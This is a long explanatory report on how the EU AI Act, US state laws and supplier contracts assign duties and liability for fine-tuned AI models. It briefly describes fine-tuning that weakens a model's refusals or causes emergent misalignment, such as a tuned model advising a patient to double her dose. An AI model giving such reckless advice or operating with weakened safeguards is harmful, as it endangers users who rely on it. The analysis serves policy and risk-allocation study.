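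Computing power is a better guide to capability, which is closer to what the Commission wanted to measure. A model that starts giving reckless medical advice hasn't become more general or more capable. Even a regulator who ignored the one-third figure and looked only for a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk might decide the bank's model hadn't changed enough.

The test is also practical, because a customer can calculate before training starts how much computing power it will use, but can't know in advance whether it will make the model misaligned. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would make almost every customer a provider. For most models, these providers would have to write documentation and respect copyright, and neither duty would reveal misalignment. Lowering the threshold would therefore do little for safety unless the duties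 changed too.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its summary, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power, which makes the test sound more rigid than it is. As Orrick points out, other evidence of a significant change could also count, so a customer below the threshold very probably isn't a provider, but this isn't certain.

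### What a new provider has to do

A downstream modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. This limit is sensible because the modifier may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the base model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, adds that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream actors. A developer that modifies its own model can't use it to argue that somebody else is now responsible.

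It isn't clear how this applies to a closed model that a developer tunes for a customer, since both take part in the modification. The question matters little in practice while customers' fine-tuning jobs are so small.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train has such risk. If a customer modifies one of these models enough to create a new model, the Act presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. The customer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A customer using a closed service would need the developer's help with most of this.

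Firms that tune a model only for themselves may be exempt from these duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that the duties for general-purpose models generally don't apply to a company's own model if it uses the model purely for internal processes. The processes must also not be essential to a product or service for others, they must not affect people's rights, and the model must not have systemic risk.

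A bank that used its tuned model only to sort complaints might qualify for the exemption at first. If its staff came to rely on the sorting to decide which customers got a refund, the model would affect people outside the bank, and the bank could lose the exemption without retraining the model. CERRE similarly warns about back-office models that gradually come to support a service for customers.

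### Who updates the documentation

Almost all customers stay below the threshold, so the original developer is still the provider of the model. Orrick noted in September 2025 that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies with the Act. This implies that the developer remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make.

But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer what they did. When the bank tunes Llama on Bedrock, Meta can't describe the new training data, which it has never seen. The bank has the data but doesn't have to document it. So perhaps nobody has to update the documentation, even though the new data can give the model different biases and risks. Orrick argues that this could frustrate the Act's aim of making models transparent.

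How much this matters depends on who needs the documentation. The bank can look up its own training file, so it loses little. A company that buys a tuned model from a software firm could be misled, because the only official documentation might describe the base model. If the software firm sells the model under its own name, it may count as the provider regardless of the threshold. Orrick bases this exception on the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The gap is probably widest for tuned models distributed under the original name. Many tuned models on Hugging Face keep part of that name.

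The guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. If the bank ran the same job every month, it would take more than 41,000 years to reach the threshold, but a running total could matter to a company that repeatedly trains a model on very large collections of text.

A developer could close the gap by requiring customers to report their changes, but this is harder for open models. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. To keep the exemption, they must let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The guidelines allow some safety restrictions, but a developer that demanded reports from every modifier might lose the exemption. If the exemption applies, there may be no formal documentation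 for anyone to update.

### When a system becomes high-risk

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk ones. These include systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, and systems for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, arrange human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

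Article 25 lists three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, contains the current text:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can still allocate the duties differently.
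- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on computing power, and the last doesn't require any training. CERRE gives the example of a company that sends CVs and a job description to a general-purpose chatbot with a carefully written prompt and gets a ranked shortlist of applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose to recruitment, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

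The table compares the two sets of rules. It assumes that the high-risk rules already apply and that no exemption does.

| What the company does | Provider of a general-purpose model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes a model on complaint summaries for a customer-service chatbot | No | No |
| Uses an unchanged chatbot to rank job applicants | No | Yes |
| Tunes a complaint model, then uses it to decide who can borrow | No | Yes |
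| Retrains an assessed hiring system on a new kind of data | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the modification is substantial |
| Trains the 70-billion-weight model on 6 trillion more tokens | Yes | Depends on its use |

The first row is the most worrying for fine-tuning. A bank could weaken a model's refusals and let the public use it without becoming a provider under either of these rules. The bank would still have the duties that come with using an AI system, and other laws would still apply, but no regulator would treat it as having made a new model. In the second row, the company becomes a provider without changing the model.

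It makes sense for the duties to depend on use, because a mistake about who gets a job or a loan can do serious harm whether or not anybody tuned the model. The customer is also the one who knows what the model is for. In this respect the high-risk rules fit the older division of responsibility well, because they give the duty to whoever controls the relevant choice.

### Compared with what?

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

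CERRE illustrates this with a shop that buys a system for screening job applicants. Suppose the shop also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are probably substantial if the original assessment didn't cover them. The case is less clear if the shop only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, though this might change its accuracy for different groups of people. It is also unclear what happens if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

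The vendor can influence whether a customer becomes the provider by choosing how much its first assessment covers. If the vendor plans for customers to retrain the system on new applications and shows through testing that this is safe, routine retraining may not count as a substantial modification, and the customer may not become a provider. A vendor with a narrow assessment leaves more of the assessment work to its customers. The EU's revised product liability rules create a similar incentive.

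Fine-tuning makes the comparison difficult even when there is a baseline. Under the Blue Guide, a company that modifies a product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect, so a company that replaces a machine's motor can reasonably skip the tests of its paint. But a customer who fine-tunes a hiring model can't tell which of its behaviours have stayed the same without testing them. If a change to the weights could affect any of the earlier results, the customer can skip little testing under this rule, though CERRE doesn't draw this conclusion.

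General-purpose systems usually have no baseline, because nobody has assessed them for a particular high-risk purpose. CERRE concludes that looking for substantial modifications therefore can't work in the same way for these systems. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and someone in human resources starts using it to compare candidates. No one has modified the software or formally decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

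An unchanged system can also cause harm when another system it relies on changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first vendor updates the scoring to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those its vendor tested it with, and may give worse warnings. Neither the update nor its effect on the second system necessarily counts as a substantial change on its own.

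### Lighter techniques

Any threshold can encourage companies to choose lighter techniques, such as adapters, to stay below it. This is hardly a concern for general-purpose models at present, because the limit is hundreds of thousands of times higher than what a customer uses.

The high-risk rules give companies a more realistic incentive to avoid an assessment. A company might rewrite the system prompt instead of retraining the model, or split a large retraining job into small updates that each look like maintenance. Rewriting the prompt would often be an improvement, because people can read a prompt and delete it. Splitting the job would avoid the assessment without making the model any safer.

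CERRE's suggested list of changes that might be substantial includes revised system prompts, new tools and altered safety filters as well as fine-tuning, so a customer wouldn't automatically avoid the rules by switching from fine-tuning to another technique. CERRE also proposes that regulators consider periodically reviewing whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

CERRE is at least as concerned about the opposite problem, that strict rules would discourage companies from improving their systems. This is reasonable, since some updates fix faults. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, is a member of CERRE and contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although the paper presents its conclusions as the author's own.

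### Information flows one way

When a customer becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must still share enough technical documentation for the customer to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer targeted access for testing.

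This would help in the version of the overdose case where the developer knew its model sometimes recommended a double dose. If the telehealth firm's service were a high-risk system, and the developer had supplied the original system, the developer would have to disclose the fault. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing what help they will give. That rule has no such exception, and CERRE finds it unclear how the two rules interact.

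The Act doesn't appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about a modification. It's also unclear whether the original provider has to look for modifications itself, which would be hard for a company with thousands of customers. The original provider might never learn that a particular kind of fine-tuning tends to make its model unsafe, and so couldn't warn the next customer.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

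The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before August 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until 2 December 2027 for purposes such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. It also introduced fines for companies that fail to give a new provider the help that Article 25 requires. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was due to take effect three days later.

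The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared that month. The others were still in development.

High-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring system put on the market in early 2027 might remain exempt for years, then come under the rules because somebody fine-tuned it. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts as a significant change in design.

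Guidelines could resolve that question and many of CERRE's. The Commission must issue them on both Article 25 and substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the documents the Commission planned to develop during 2026. In June, CERRE described them as forthcoming, although the Commission had by then published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

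### State laws in the United States

Under Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, anyone who "intentionally and substantially" modified an AI system counted as a developer. The law defined such a modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

A small fine-tuning job could meet that definition, because it depends on the effect of the change and not on computing power. The bank would probably count as a developer if it tuned a lending model on old decisions that had favoured men, but not if the training made the model reckless in a way unrelated to discrimination. Colorado's lawmakers have since reopened the law, first by delaying it to June 2026, so the 2024 definition shows how a state could write such a rule but may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

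California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concerns only the largest models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power. The bank's tuning job is about 24 million times too small, so the bank wouldn't become a frontier developer even if it tuned a frontier model.

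Fine-tuning can still create duties for the original developer under SB 53, which requires the developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. That phrase clearly fits a major update for all customers. It is less clear whether the phrase could cover a version that the developer tunes and runs for a single bank.

New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 included some smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither approach would reach a customer that uses a few hours of computing time to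 fine-tune a model on its own examples.

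## What contracts say about fine-tuned models, and what they leave out

A typical tuning job is far too small to make the customer a provider under the AI Act, and a court may find that none of the companies involved was careless. The companies can still agree in advance who pays for a failure. But suppliers' standard terms give detailed rules on copyright claims and almost none on models whose behaviour has changed.

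### What the customer gets

The AWS Customer Agreement, updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), covers everything AWS sells. The AWS Service Terms, dated 11 May (AWS, 2026), add rules for individual products such as Bedrock.

OpenAI has a similar pair. The details below come from the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement and from its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer Services Agreement dated 1 January 2026, which keeps the same limit on damages. The site also gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Customers who download Llama 3.3 accept a licence that Meta published in December 2024.

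| Terms | Rights in the tuned model | Warranty | Who decides whether the answers are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer has exclusive use | None | Customer, because outputs count as its own content |
| OpenAI | Customer owns its inputs and outputs but no part of the service | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | Customer |
| Anthropic | Customer owns outputs; no separate rule for tuned models | None on the quality of the service or its outputs | Customer |
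| Llama 3.3 licence | Customer owns the changes it makes | None | Customer |

Cloud contracts can give a customer exclusive use of a tuned model without giving it ownership. AWS promises that the developer of a model on Bedrock can't access a customer's tuned version, and that AWS will use it only to run the service or comply with the law. But customers may not extract the weights. Microsoft (2024) similarly promised customers that only they could use models tuned on their data. An older version of Google's terms, which the Japanese page *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)* reproduces, gave customers "sole access" to use the Google models they tuned. These promises keep a bank's tuned model away from its competitors, but they don't let the bank examine the weights or keep a copy when the contract ends.

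OpenAI's warranty is the strongest in the table, but it would rarely help after a failure. OpenAI's documentation describes safety tests in 13 categories, so a customer could complain if OpenAI released a tuned model without running them. If the model passed the tests and later generated advice for a patient to double her dose, the service would still have worked as documented. Features OpenAI labels beta or preview have no warranty.

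AWS doesn't intend its AI services "to be used by themselves for any clinical decision-making", and makes customers responsible for any liability if they use them that way. OpenAI doesn't intend its services for diagnosis or treatment. If the telehealth firm from the overdose example let a tuned model answer dosing questions without a clinician's approval, it would be going against its supplier's advice, which would weaken its position in any dispute.

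### Indemnities cover copyright, not overdoses

AWS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from specified claims. They introduced these while copyright lawsuits against AI companies were undecided. Angela Dunning, a partner at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, told NZ Herald that the test cases could take a long time to resolve, which created uncertainty for users.

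The indemnities cover only claims about intellectual property, such as a publisher's complaint that a chatbot copied its text. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and the model's output. Microsoft covers configurable services only if the customer has put all the required safety measures in place, according to its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply their usual limit on damages to these indemnities.

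None of the five contracts commits the provider to pay if a model injures a patient or gives a pensioner reckless financial advice. Whether fine-tuning cancels the indemnity therefore makes no difference for most of the harm that emergent misalignment could cause, because the indemnity never covered it.

A bank that tunes Llama on Bedrock may not be covered for copyright claims. In May, AWS's list of indemnified AI services contained only Amazon's own models and products, but ConductAtlas records that AWS added more services on 20 August. Meta's licence offers no indemnity and requires the customer to protect Meta against claims arising from the customer's use of Llama.

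### How fine-tuning removes cover

Suppliers reduce their indemnities for modified models in three ways, and a few words can determine who pays.

The simplest exclusion denies indemnity to all tuned models. NZ Herald reported that Google's indemnity didn't extend to models customers had fine-tuned on their own data, whereas Microsoft's did. The article seems to predate Amazon's Nova models, so Google or Microsoft may have changed its terms since. In April, Google Cloud's (2026) list of indemnified services covered "generally available versions" of Gemini and other models. A Gemini model tuned for one bank arguably isn't generally available, but the bank could argue that the base model is.

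AWS uses a narrower exclusion. A customer that tunes a covered model loses the indemnity only if the infringement "would not have occurred but for" the tuning. AWS still pays if the unmodified model would have copied the same text.

Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply "to the extent" that a claim arises from the customer's modifications or data. That wording could let an arbitrator divide a claim, so that Anthropic pays for the part its own model caused.

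OpenAI's *Business Terms* excluded claims to the extent that they arose from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The May 2025 Services Agreement, which replaced those terms, mentions only "modification". Both OpenAI and the customer take part in tuning, so it isn't obvious which of them made the modification.

OpenAI has a separate indemnity for copyright claims about a model's output. It doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. That exception would be unnecessary if OpenAI never covered fine-tuned models, so a customer with the rights to its files probably keeps this cover. The customer could still lose it by disabling or ignoring safety features. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but it would be hard to argue that a customer who didn't know this was happening had disabled a safety feature.

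### A causal question with money attached

Suppose a publisher claims $500,000 because the bank's tuned chatbot copied a passage from the publisher's guide to personal finance. Investigators repeat the user's question many times, and the tuned model copies the passage in 1% of its answers. The table shows what the supplier would pay if the base model copied it in 0.6% or 0.4% of answers.

| Exclusion | Base model copies in 0.6% | Base model copies in 0.4% |
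|---|---|---|
| All tuned models | $0 | $0 |
| Claims that would not have arisen but for tuning | $500,000 | $0 |
| Claims to the extent that they arise from tuning | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The same calculation as for the overdose gives a 40% chance that tuning caused the copy in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. The middle exclusion therefore applies only in the second case, where tuning is the more likely cause. The last row assumes that an arbitrator would divide the claim in proportion to the two rates, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises.

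Under AWS's wording, a small difference between two measured rates can decide whether the supplier pays everything or nothing. If the true copying rate were 0.5% for the base model and 1% for the tuned model, 10,000 answers from each would typically contain about 50 copies from the base model, give or take 14, and 100 from the tuned model, give or take 20, so the result could fall on either side of the threshold by chance.

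More testing would solve that problem, but not the harder one of a claim that needed both the developer's training and the customer's tuning. Suppose the developer trained the base model on the publisher's guide without permission, but the model never repeats the passage until the bank tunes it on ordinary letters about savings. The claim would not have arisen without the tuning, so the exclusion applies. It also would not have arisen if the developer had left the guide out, but the exclusion depends only on the customer's contribution. The customer would lose its indemnity for the developer's use of copyrighted text, which is the risk such indemnities are mainly meant to address.

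The "to the extent" wording is fairer in principle because it allows for both contributions, but someone has to calculate the shares. As with the overdose, no experiment can determine those shares when both causes are necessary.

AWS also requires the customer to keep and provide enough records to show whether it qualifies for the indemnity, and AWS controls the defence of the claim. The bank can run the comparison only while it has access to both models. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, so other customers may never learn how an arbitrator interpreted the exclusion.

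A total exclusion is the worst of the three for customers, but it is predictable. A bank that knows it has no cover can look for insurance or decide not to fine-tune. Under AWS's exclusion, the bank may not find out whether it had cover until after an expensive investigation.

### A $2 million claim and a $40,000 cap

Standard terms also limit what a customer can recover for harm that the indemnity doesn't cover. Suppose the telehealth firm paid its supplier $40,000 over the last twelve months, and the patient's overdose cost the firm $2 million. Even if the supplier was wholly to blame, a cap equal to twelve months' fees would leave the firm short by

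$2,000,000 − $40,000 = $1,960,000.

The supplier would pay at most 2% of the loss. It might pay nothing, because all three companies also exclude indirect losses, and a supplier could argue that compensation the firm paid to someone else is an indirect loss.

AWS's liability cap counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss, so a bank that spends $5 million a year with AWS but only $40,000 of it on Bedrock would have a $40,000 cap for a loss caused by Bedrock. OpenAI's cap counts everything the customer paid it, and doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer that knew its model recommended double doses and hid this might therefore lose the protection of the cap. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

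The customer also agrees to cover some of the supplier's losses, with no cap. AWS's customers agree to cover its losses from other people's claims about the customers' use of the services. OpenAI's customers do the same for claims related to their applications or content, including the model's answers. If the patient sued OpenAI and won $2 million, OpenAI could try to recover all of it from the firm, whereas the firm could recover only $40,000 from OpenAI if the patient sued the firm instead.

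Courts in many American states interpret such promises narrowly when a company wants a customer to pay for the company's own negligence, so OpenAI might not succeed. Anthropic asks for less. Its customers cover claims about the data they supply and about prohibited uses, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's breach of the agreement or violation of the law.

The argument for liability caps is reasonable. A supplier that charges a small firm $40,000 doesn't know what every tuned model is for and can't price the risk of a medical disaster into each request, which is why caps are normal in cloud contracts. But while a customer of ordinary cloud services can reduce its exposure by checking its own settings, a customer with a tuned model can test carefully and still miss the fault. The usual cap therefore leaves that customer with a risk it can't fully control.

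Customers with enough bargaining power can get better terms. OpenAI's version of the Services Agreement for US government buyers removes the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for deaths and injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. These changes are partly due to federal law, which restricts open-ended financial promises by government agencies, but they show that OpenAI can sell the same services without these protections.

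### Sharing the cost of an unforeseen change

Other customers could ask for clauses that deal with fine-tuning directly. The clauses and figures suggested here are illustrations and don't come from existing agreements.

In the clean-data version of the overdose, where perhaps nobody was careless, standard terms leave the loss with the customer. A better agreement would start with a baseline test record:

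*Before release, the parties will run the agreed prompts on the base model and the tuned model under the same settings. Each will keep the answers, model versions, random seed and filter settings for five years.*

This is the paired test described earlier, with both parties agreeing beforehand to accept the result as evidence. It would give the customer safety scores for its own model. OpenAI's standard terms don't promise these scores, though OpenAI will send a customer an independent audit of its security controls once a year on request. A supplier might object that the prompts and scores would show attackers how its tests work. To address this, the parties could use the customer's prompts and keep the supplier's separate.

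AWS's standard terms already include a small part of this idea. Customers may run comparative tests of AWS's services, but they must give AWS the information it would need to repeat them.

The agreement could then divide losses that neither side caused by breaking a promise. If L is the loss, d is an amount the customer always pays first, s is the supplier's share of the rest and M is the most the supplier will pay, then the supplier pays the smaller of M and

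s × (L − d).

If the loss is $2 million, d is $100,000 and s is one half, the formula gives $950,000. If M is $500,000, the supplier pays that amount and the customer bears the other $1.5 million. The customer still bears most of the loss, so it has a good reason to test, but it recovers more than twelve times as much as under the $40,000 cap.

If one such customer in 1,000 had a claim this large each year, the supplier's expected cost would be $500 per customer, or 1.25% of the customer's $40,000 in fees. At one in 50, it would be $10,000, or 25% of the fees. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the true rate for fine-tuned models, which gives suppliers a reason to hesitate.

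The more serious objection is that these losses may not be independent. If one base model reacts badly to a common kind of training, 1,000 customers could claim $500,000 each in the same year, or $500 million in total. Suppliers would probably insist on an annual limit on payments to all customers combined. That would make the promise affordable, but customers would recover the smallest share of their losses in the year when most of them had claims.

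### What only the developer knows

In the known-tendency version, the developer had seen the base model recommend double doses and told nobody. A notice clause would deal with this more cheaply than a lawsuit:

*The developer will notify the customer within ten working days of confirming a tendency that could cause serious harm in the customer's stated use. The cap does not apply to losses that result from a failure to do so.*

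The words "stated use" also require the customer to tell the developer how it will use the model. A developer can't warn a telehealth firm about dosing errors if it thinks the firm is using the model to write appointment reminders.

Developers would object that they see thousands of strange answers in testing and can't report them all, and that a warning could teach attackers how to misuse the model. The words "confirming" and "serious harm" are meant to limit what developers must report, and a confidentiality duty is meant to keep warnings from attackers. A developer might also have a realistic fear that any notice would become evidence against it, but concealing the fault is riskier because a court could treat concealment as gross negligence.

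The notice also has to reach the right customer. On Bedrock, the developer of the base model can't see a customer's tuned version. AWS may tell developers how customers use their models, as long as it doesn't share the customers' content. The clause would therefore have to require the platform to pass warnings on to customers, which the platform could do without revealing their names to the developer.

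### Changed filters and retired models

Standard terms give customers little protection when a platform changes a filter. OpenAI must notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. But loosening a filter lets the model answer more questions, so a supplier could argue that the change reduced nothing. AWS promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance.

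A retest clause would require the platform to give customers 30 days' notice before loosening a filter, and access to both versions during that time. The customer could rerun its baseline prompts, compare the results and add its own filter if necessary. The clause can exempt emergency changes that make a filter stricter, since those are usually the changes platforms need to make quickly when somebody finds a new attack.

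The customer would also need data after an incident, so it could ask the platform to preserve the request, the answer, the filter's decision and the versions of everything involved, and to release them within a fixed time. Platforms could fairly object to handing over anything that reveals another customer's traffic or the exact threshold of a safety test, but an independent expert could examine that material and report only the result.

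These records make a causal default rule possible. Such a rule decides which side has to prove what:

*If the tuned model passed the agreed tests, and only the platform has changed its part of the service since, the platform's change is presumed to have caused a new failure of the tested kind.*

The platform could rebut this presumption by running the old version and showing the same failure. A similar rule could apply if either party loses records it promised to keep. A clean test doesn't prove that a fault was absent, so the presumption should apply only to failures common enough that the baseline test would probably have found them.

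Retiring a base model destroys this kind of evidence, because nobody can repeat the test without the model. AWS promises at least twelve months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" that a customer is using, but it is debatable whether one model among many on Bedrock counts as material. AWS can also end the agreement immediately if a partner stops supplying technology that AWS relies on.

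A customer could ask the supplier to keep both models available for testing for two years after retirement. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which costs only a few dollars a month to store. Running it again would cost more, but only for the hours an investigation needed. A developer of closed models might worry more about security, since a thief could steal any stored copy. The developer could keep the copy itself and run the agreed tests while an independent expert watched.

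### When there are several suppliers

Each of these clauses binds only the companies that sign it, which is a problem when several companies have contributed to the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that some models come with the seller's own licence. For example, customers who use AI21 Labs' models on Bedrock buy them from AI21 Labs and accept its terms. AWS also sells and bills for access to Anthropic's separate Claude Platform, but Anthropic's commercial terms apply.

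Suppose the bank buys its complaint summariser from a software firm that tuned Llama on Bedrock. The bank has a contract with the firm, and the firm has a contract with AWS and a licence from Meta. If the summariser fails, the bank's only contractual claim is against the firm. The firm might recover twelve months' Bedrock fees from AWS, but it would almost certainly recover nothing from Meta.

The bank could make the software firm responsible for the whole service and leave it to recover money from its own suppliers. This is simple for the bank and resembles how EU product liability law treats an injured person. But a small firm would then pay for AWS's and Meta's mistakes with almost no right to recover the money, and one large claim might bankrupt it.

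The companies could instead agree on fixed shares for losses that didn't result from a broken promise. For example, if the developer and the platform set aside $500,000 between them, the developer might pay $300,000 and the platform $200,000. A company that had broken a promise, such as the duty to warn, would pay first. Fixed shares are arbitrary, but they would spare the companies from measuring how much the base model and the tuning each contributed to the weights.

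A platform would object that it didn't design the model, and a developer would object that it didn't choose the training data. Both objections are true, and the parties could negotiate percentages that reflect them. The plan fails when a developer gives away an open-weight model. Meta receives no fee from most people who download Llama and has no reason to sign. The bank, the software firm and the platform would have to divide Meta's share or leave the bank to bear it.

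### When the law requires an agreement

Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of such a system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Tools and components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under such a licence.

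A bank that tuned a model to decide who can borrow could use this rule to ask for several of the clauses above, especially notice of known tendencies and access for testing. The rule wouldn't help with the bank's complaint chatbot, which isn't high-risk. It also concerns compliance rather than compensation, so a supplier could satisfy it and still cap its liability at $40,000.

The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Public bodies already have EU model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists revised in 2025. The clauses cover matters such as risk management, data quality and record-keeping, and would be a sensible starting point for baseline tests. They leave liability to the rest of the contract, including who pays when the tests miss something.

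### People who never signed

A contract can't take away the patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to it. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to anyone outside it, so she can't enforce a promise that OpenAI made to the telehealth firm, but this doesn't stop her from suing OpenAI for negligence or for a defective product. The agreement's cap of twelve months' fees doesn't limit what she can recover either.

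The contract can decide which company bears the cost in the end. But a bankrupt customer can't keep its promise to repay a supplier, so even a supplier with very favourable terms has reason to care whether its customers test their models.

The law also overrides some terms between the companies themselves. AWS and OpenAI acknowledge that they can't limit liability where the law forbids it. California law, which governs OpenAI's agreement for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In the United Kingdom, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

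### Insurance may not fill the gap

A firm that can't recover its loss from a supplier would normally turn to its insurer. General liability policies pay when a business injures somebody, and older ones rarely mentioned AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, introduced standard exclusions for generative AI that American insurers can use. The broader version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation.

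These exclusions are optional, and a telehealth firm may have separate malpractice cover, so its protection depends on the policies it holds. If its liability policy contains the broader exclusion, that policy does not cover the overdose, whether the developer, the platform or the firm's training caused it, because the injury arose from generative AI.
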